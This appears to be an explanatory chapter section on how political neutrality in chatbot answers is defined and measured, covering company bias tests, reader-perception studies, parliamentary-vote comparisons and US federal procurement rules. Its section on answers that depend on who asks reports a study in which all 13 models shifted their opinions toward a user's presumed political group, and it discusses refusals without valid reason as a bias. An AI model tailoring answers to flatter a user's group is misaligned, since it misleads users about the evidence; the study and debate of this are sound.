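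Google and Meta also announced stronger measures against misuse of their AI tools, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Have Strengthened Election Security Against AI-Driven Disinformation*, a summary of a New York Times report. Meta and other social networks had earlier cut their user safety and disinformation teams, according to the same summary.

These are mostly the companies' own descriptions of their plans, and enforcement could differ. The Guardian report that UA.News summarises describes a false story that a Senate candidate in Texas had received psychiatric treatment. The story became a false one about a suicide attempt in conservative Spanish-language media. Roberta Braga, who heads the institute that traced the change, said that platforms apply their rules more consistently in English than in Spanish. Labelling the English version as false would not also label the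 Spanish one.

ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, assessed Meta, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok in *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026). It found that platforms had reduced professional fact-checking and safety staff in favour of crowds and automated systems, and said that relying mainly on these was untested in a fast-moving election. The companies disclosed little about how their AI features worked or how far they had replaced human oversight. European Union law gives approved researchers a right to platform data, but in the United States platforms choose whether to grant access. Without that data, outsiders can't calculate how many acceptable posts a platform removed for each false one.

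## Labelling a language model's answers as politically neutral

A voter who doubts the Ward 5 post may ask a chatbot about it. The chatbot's developers want supporters of every party to be able to trust the answer. To check whether they can, developers have people or model graders label sample answers as politically neutral or biased, but "neutral" is as ambiguous a label as "misinformation".

### Five meanings of neutrality

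Suppose the voter asks, "Did voter fraud decide the mayor's race?" An audit found four fraudulent ballots, the mayor won by 900 votes, and many of the loser's supporters distrust the auditors. People might call an answer neutral because the chatbot

- expresses no opinion of its own,
- treats opposed requests equally, such as one for a speech claiming that fraud decided the race and one for a speech denying it,
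- gives both sides balanced coverage,
- follows the evidence, whichever side it helps, or
- gives an answer that readers on both sides accept as fair.

The table applies these meanings to three possible replies. The first is "I don't comment on disputed elections." The second is "Some residents believe fraud decided the race and others don't, and both have serious concerns." The third is "No. An audit found four fraudulent ballots, and the mayor won by 900 votes."

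| | Refusal | Both sides | Audit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | yes | yes | yes, unless a factual conclusion counts as an opinion |
| Equal treatment | yes, if it refuses both sides' questions | yes, if it always answers like this | yes, if it checks both sides' claims as strictly |
| Balanced coverage | no, it covers neither side | yes | no |
| Fidelity to evidence | no | no, it suggests that the evidence is evenly split | yes |
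| Acceptance by both sides | perhaps | probably | not by people who distrust the auditors |

No reply passes every test. A longer reply could give the audit result and explain why some people distrust it, but the chatbot's developers would still have to decide how much space the distrust deserves. The two speeches are a harder case. If the chatbot makes them equally persuasive, it helps one campaigner spread a false claim, but adding a warning to only one speech treats the campaigners differently. The tests conflict less on questions that evidence can't settle, such as whether voters should have to show identification.

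### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. A model grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five kinds of bias, then gives an overall score. The examples here are invented, apart from the use of scare quotes.

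| Kind of bias | Example in an answer about election fraud |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | putting the user's word "stolen" in scare quotes |
| Escalating the user's view | "You're right to be furious about this theft." |
| Expressing a political opinion | "I think the mayor should resign." |
| Covering one side only | giving only the case for voter identification |
| Refusing without a valid reason | "I can't discuss elections." |

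These categories partly cover the first three meanings of neutrality, but none is about accuracy itself. One-sided coverage counts as bias only where several "legitimate" viewpoints exist, so someone has to decide whether the fraud claim is legitimate before the grader can penalise an answer for omitting it. A refusal counts as bias unless OpenAI's Model Spec justifies it.

OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and says its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. That reduction is hard to interpret because even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to demonstrate objectivity did not score zero. A 30% fall from 0.107 leads to 0.075. If the reference answers scored 0.05, that fall would remove more than half of the avoidable bias (from 0.057 to 0.025), but if they scored 0.01, it would remove only a third.

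OpenAI also estimates that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The company acknowledges that the figure is low partly because politically slanted questions are rare. If one response in 100 concerned politics, up to 1% of the political responses could show bias and the estimate would still be correct.

The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and did worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. They may be more easily swayed to the left, but the prompts may also differ in strength. In OpenAI's published examples on immigration, the user in the charged liberal prompt calls border policy racist and mentions dying children, while the user in the charged conservative prompt speaks of an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the border safer. The result depends on OpenAI having matched the prompts well, and nobody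 can say exactly how angry a conservative question must be to match an angry liberal one.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) tests equal treatment more directly, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair make the same kind of request, such as for an essay, a story, a joke or an assessment of evidence, from opposed political positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded whether answers mentioned opposing views and whether the model being tested refused.

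| Model | Even-handed pairs | Tested with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | no |
| Grok 4 | 96% | yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | yes |

A *system prompt* consists of instructions given to the model before the conversation. Claude's included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic says such prompts can make a substantial difference. GPT-5 had no system prompt, so its lower score may partly reflect how it was tested. Anthropic regards the differences among the top four models as too small to matter.

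A model can do well on one measure and less well on another. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, more than any other model, but refused 5% of requests. Grok 4 acknowledged opposing views in 34% of its answers and hardly ever refused.

The test also fits some questions better than others. If one prompt asks for an argument that fraud decided the mayor's race and the other for an argument that it didn't, an honest model can offer much stronger evidence for the second. It would then score lower for being accurate. Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate and to offer several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, but the even-handedness score has no separate check of the facts.

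To test its grader, Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic had other models grade some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time and with Opus 4.1 94% of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. These figures don't correct for chance. Across the six models, about 90% of pairs counted as even-handed, and two graders who each passed that share at random would agree on about 81%. On that assumption, the 92% corresponds to a kappa of about (0.92 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81), or 0.58, which is respectable but less impressive than the raw figure.

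The graders disagreed most about Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude failed such pairs because the user hadn't received what they asked for. GPT-5 also tolerated larger differences in persuasiveness. So part of Llama's low score depends on whether a pair with one evasive answer counts as equal treatment.

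### Companies that grade by their own definitions

One objection to both tests is that the company wrote the definition, chose the questions and used its own model as the grader. It may also have trained its models to meet the same definition. If so, a good score shows that the training worked but is weak evidence that people would find the answers fair. OpenAI says it wanted a test it could use to train its models as well as to check them.

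The companies have partial answers. OpenAI checked the grader's scores against its reference answers and says it published its definitions to help others build their own tests and to hold itself accountable. Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions so that anyone can repeat the test with other settings. It also used a competitor's model as a second grader, and two competitors' models scored slightly higher than Claude. Anthropic concedes that there is no agreed definition of political bias and that other measures might give quite different results.

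A competitor's grader is a good check on whether Claude favours its own answers. It can't show whether equal depth and evidence are the right things to measure, because both graders received the same instructions. Models can also label very differently when given the same definition. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), Vlahos, Bied and De Bie gave four models the same definition of neutrality and had them judge 1,394 pairs of Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about members of governments. Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by xAI's model Grok. DeepSeek-V4-Pro called 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude Opus 4.6 called 25% neutral.

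The definition came from Wikipedia's own policy, so it could have favoured Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues therefore removed it from the prompt for a sample of articles, and about 86% of the ratings stayed the same. The choice of judge mattered much more than whether the prompt contained the definition. Still, all four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased on average, though Grok did so by the smallest margin. The judges agreed on which encyclopedia was more neutral even though they disagreed about how often either was neutral. A company's claim that a new model is less biased than its predecessor may therefore be more reliable than its claim that the new model is hardly biased at all. But the ranking would also be wrong if all the judges shared a bias.

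*Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that such biases exist. It found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left articles but only 2.0% of far-right ones. These errors don't follow simply from the models' own politics, since one might expect a left-leaning judge to see neutral articles as right-leaning. They also depend on who decided that the articles were neutral.

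### How readers perceive the answers

Human readers can test language models for political slant independently of AI companies. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymous answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) reproduces their summary. Across 180,126 assessments, respondents, including many Democrats, perceived nearly all the models as significantly left-leaning. One widely used model appeared to lean left on 24 of the 30 topics. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

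Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that people perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. In Anthropic's later test, Gemini also ranked as the most neutral, and GPT-5 ranked fifth out of six. The two studies used different models and methods, so their results support each other only loosely.

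Both Republicans and Democrats saw a slant, so Republicans' own politics probably don't explain it. But this agreement doesn't show that the answers were wrong. The audit result in the mayor's race would sound like the mayor's party to almost everyone because it supports what that party says. Ratings of perceived slant measure acceptance, the fifth meaning of neutrality, and people can rate an accurate answer as slanted.

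Westwood and colleagues also told models to take a neutral stance. The answers became more ambivalent, people saw them as more neutral, and Republicans reported somewhat more interest in using the models. Most of the topics involved trade-offs between values, where ambivalence is often reasonable. On the question about fraud, though, the same instruction could lead a chatbot to reply that both sides have serious concerns instead of reporting the audit result. Training on perceived neutrality alone would reward that change.

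### Answers that depend on who asks

A chatbot could also win acceptance by telling each side what it wants to hear. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. The 13 models they tested included some from 2026, such as Kimi K2.5 and Gemma 4. Each model read a short news item with evidence for both sides and gave its opinion. In one condition, the prompt described the user as belonging to a political group, such as "Committed Conservatives". In another, the user stated an opinion. Three grader models then scored each answer from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

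All 13 models shifted towards the presumed views of the user's group, by up to 9 points, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Models that shifted a lot with a group label often shifted little with a stated opinion, and Kimi K2.5 even moved away from the user's opinion. The share of answers that graders flagged for treating one position as the only defensible one rose from 18% without information about the user to 30% with a group label and 38% with an opinion.

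The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because its prompt asked for an analysis "for a user" and then described that user, which a model could take as an instruction to adapt. But a test that gives the model no information about the user would miss the problem. Both sides might be satisfied with a chatbot that told a conservative fraud was probably decisive and told a progressive it wasn't.

Fu and colleagues also compared the graders with people on 100 answers. The average grader score had a correlation of 0.63 with the human ratings, so one accounted for about 39% of the variance in the other. With so few answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7. The answers came from the condition with both a group label and an opinion, where the graders agreed least with one another, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.76 on how far answers had shifted. So the graders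 matched people roughly as well as they matched each other on these difficult cases.

The human check covered how far left or right an answer was, but not whether it was neutral. An answer could score zero because it refused the question, gave a balanced summary or firmly supported a moderate policy.

### Comparing models with parties in parliament

Using real parliamentary votes avoids some of the problems with invented questions. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) collected 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, along with the parties' votes. They told language models to vote for or against each motion, and also let them abstain on the Spanish ones.

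Political scientists had already placed the parties on two scales, one for economic policy and one for social and cultural values. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted a party's position from its votes, then applied it to each model's votes. They concluded that the models tend to be centre-left on economics and liberal on culture, and also found a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

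The Dutch results fit the first conclusion poorly. The models scored roughly 4 to 6 on the economic scale, around the midpoint between left (0) and right (10). They scored 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, much closer to the moderate and mildly traditional parties than to the progressive ones, which scored 1 to 2. Whether these models count as left-liberal therefore depends on which parties one compares them with.

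A model that tends to answer "for" will also resemble whichever parties support the most motions, even if that habit doesn't reflect an ideology. Because the formula was fitted only to parties, its predictions may be unreliable for a model that votes unlike any of them. The researchers checked that the pattern held when they reworded the prompt, but they tested older and mostly small models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, so the positions may not apply to current chatbots.

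A vote is also an opinion, so any model that votes fails the first test of neutrality. Parliamentary votes show which parties a model resembles when it has to choose, but not whether it would output that choice unprompted when a voter asks for information.

### Training for truth and political lean

An accurate model can look biased on a test that defines neutrality as equal support for both sides, just as a neutral classifier can flag one party's posts more often. If the evidence supports the left on seven of the test's ten factual disputes, a perfectly accurate model will agree with the left 70% of the time. A different set of ten disputes could produce the opposite result.

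Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for a connection between truth and political lean in reward models. They trained models of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false answers, which included facts from Wikipedia, scientific knowledge and simple everyday facts. They measured the rewards these models gave to 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, the models gave left-leaning statements higher rewards on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

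The researchers first suspected that the training data contained political material. They found very little, about 2% of one collection and under 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also tested whether true answers and left-leaning statements shared a style, such as using fewer negative words. A simple model that learned only from short word sequences showed a similar political pattern on just one of the four collections, so style didn't seem to explain most of the lean.

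The remaining explanations lead to different conclusions about whether the model or the yardstick is biased:

- The left-leaning statements in the test may have been better supported by evidence. The models would then be right to reward them, and the test would be a poor measure of bias.
- GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more careful or plausible. That would also be a fault in the test.
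- The models may have learned from their original training text to associate scientific language with left-leaning views. The bias would then be in the models.

The results by topic count against the idea that the models learned only what is true. The models favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions but right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty. Scientific knowledge can't settle whether the death penalty is justified, so the models must have learned something else as well. A better test would have experts from both political sides rate how well the evidence supports each statement, then compare rewards within pairs of equally well-supported statements. Fulay and colleagues do not reach a conclusion about the cause.

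Fulay and colleagues also found a left-leaning preference in three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human comparisons. So truthfulness data isn't the only source of the lean, and removing it from training wouldn't necessarily make a chatbot more balanced.

### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be completely neutral but that developers can and should come closer. They give several reasons why complete neutrality is out of reach:

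1. Every answer on a political topic takes some position. Even a commitment to neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility.
2. The middle of the political spectrum is a position too, held by moderates.
3. Silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can verify neutrality. Its effects are uncertain, and nobody can be sure of another person's intentions.
5. Models learn from human data that contains biases, and their answers vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer.

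The third reason assumes that neutrality means having no effect on who wins. When a football referee applies the rules equally, the better team usually wins, and few people would call the referee biased. The fourth reason applies to effects and intentions, but anyone can check whether a chatbot refuses one party's requests more often than the other's. These arguments rule out a chatbot that is neutral in every sense, but a chatbot could still meet one specific definition, or come very close.

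Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree. That works when neutrality is defined in one way, such as by the gap between refusal rates. The phrase "closer to neutrality" is less clear when a change improves one kind of neutrality and damages another, as when a chatbot replaces the audit result with an account of both sides' concerns. A developer must therefore choose a definition before measuring progress.

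Fisher and colleagues implicitly offer such a choice, because they describe eight ways to approximate neutrality and the drawbacks of each:

| Approximation | What the developer does | A drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | has the model decline to answer | may withhold useful facts, such as a voter's rights |
| Avoidance | has it give related information instead | frustrates users and can hint at a view |
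| Reasonable pluralism | has it present every reasonable view | someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | labels a biased answer as biased | the answer can still influence readers |
| Uniform neutrality | has it answer everyone in the same way | users have less control |
| Reflective neutrality | gives users a model that shares their lean | gives up impartial treatment |
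| System transparency | discloses the model's general lean | the lean remains |
| Neutrality through diversity | relies on many models with different views | offers less clarity and safety |

The 13 models in the experiment by Fu's team lacked uniform neutrality. Under reflective neutrality, their behaviour would be a deliberate feature, provided that users could choose their model instead of having it infer their politics from a label.

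Reasonable pluralism seems a poor choice for the question about fraud if it presents the fraud claim as equally credible, a danger Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. The audit result with a link to the report would serve the voter better, even though one side may call it biased. Presenting several views makes more sense for a question about whether to require identification. So a developer probably needs different standards for different questions, and the decision about which questions are factual will be controversial.

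### The US government's two principles

The US government has written its own definition for the models it buys. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025, and the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) contains its text. Federal agencies may buy only language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking:** models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
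- **Ideological neutrality:** models must be nonpartisan and must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order's first principle requires fidelity to evidence, and the second comes closest to requiring that a model have no opinion. Compliance with the second also depends on the developer's intention. If training for accuracy accidentally shifts a model to the left, as may have happened in the experiment by Fulay's team, the developer hasn't obviously broken the rule against intentionally encoding ideological judgements. Vendors can also comply by disclosing such judgements, for instance in a published system prompt, so something like Fisher's transparency can substitute for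 neutrality under the order.

The order gives examples of bias, such as an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. The only dogma it names is DEI, so its definition emphasizes one side's errors more. The later guidance repeats the principle without the words "such as DEI".

### What sellers have to do

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued that guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The guidance requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to obtain from sellers at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

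An agency can also ask for information such as system prompts, content filters, changes made to comply with foreign rules, and results of bias tests. One example in the guidance is a test with pairs of political prompts, the kind Anthropic had published a month earlier. The guidance doesn't set a passing score or specify who should write the prompts.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They should change existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and before extending them at the latest. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles there. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. Under the order, the seller then pays the cost of taking the model out of service. The guidance expires after two years, in December 2027, unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

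The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) defends the order as protecting Americans from answers that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy untruthful ones. This distinction between regulating and buying is somewhat convincing, since any buyer may set requirements for a product. It is less convincing if companies sell the same model to everyone and adjust it to suit their largest customers. The order also tells OMB to leave sellers room for different approaches, which is reasonable given the lack of an agreed definition.

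Critics consider the rules too vague or too weak. Hall, who helped measure perceived slant, objects in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that the administration hasn't explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that sellers evaluate their own models, that users' complaints may reach only the seller, and that large existing contracts can continue without review.

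Her main example is Grok. She and other campaigners told OMB that it had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and Holocaust-denial talking points, yet the government kept expanding its use. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, told a Senate subcommittee that the penalties for selling the government an untruthful model are "pretty harsh". Hickok replies that the administration hasn't imposed any. In Anthropic's test, Grok 4 gave even-handed answers to 96% of the prompt pairs. That result is compatible with the campaigners' complaint, because a model can help Democrats and Republicans equally well and still repeat falsehoods about history.

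### The purchasing clause of autumn 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has weakened the wording in its own contracts. Its first draft, on 6 March 2026, required contractors to follow the Unbiased AI Principles and prohibited "partisan or ideological judgments", according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had serious objections, including to the language about unbiased AI.

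GSA issued the clause in late September. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the term "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design a model that answers factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. If the government ends a contract because of a violation, the contractor pays at most 25% of the affected order's value towards removing the model.

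The clause takes effect on 19 October 2026, though contracting officers can already use it. It remains policy until GSA withdraws it or replaces it through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The clause doesn't repeal the president's order, which still tells agencies to include both principles in their contracts, so it isn't obvious how a contract with only the new wording would satisfy the order.

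The government also keeps the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and it can suspend a model at any time. Government testing partly answers the complaint that companies grade themselves, but it hands the grading to a buyer with political interests. If a federal tester asked a model whether fraud had decided an election that the president's party lost, the model's answer could be graded as truthful or as ideological, depending on who wrote the grader's instructions. Publishing the prompts, instructions and scores would let outsiders check which standard the tester had used.
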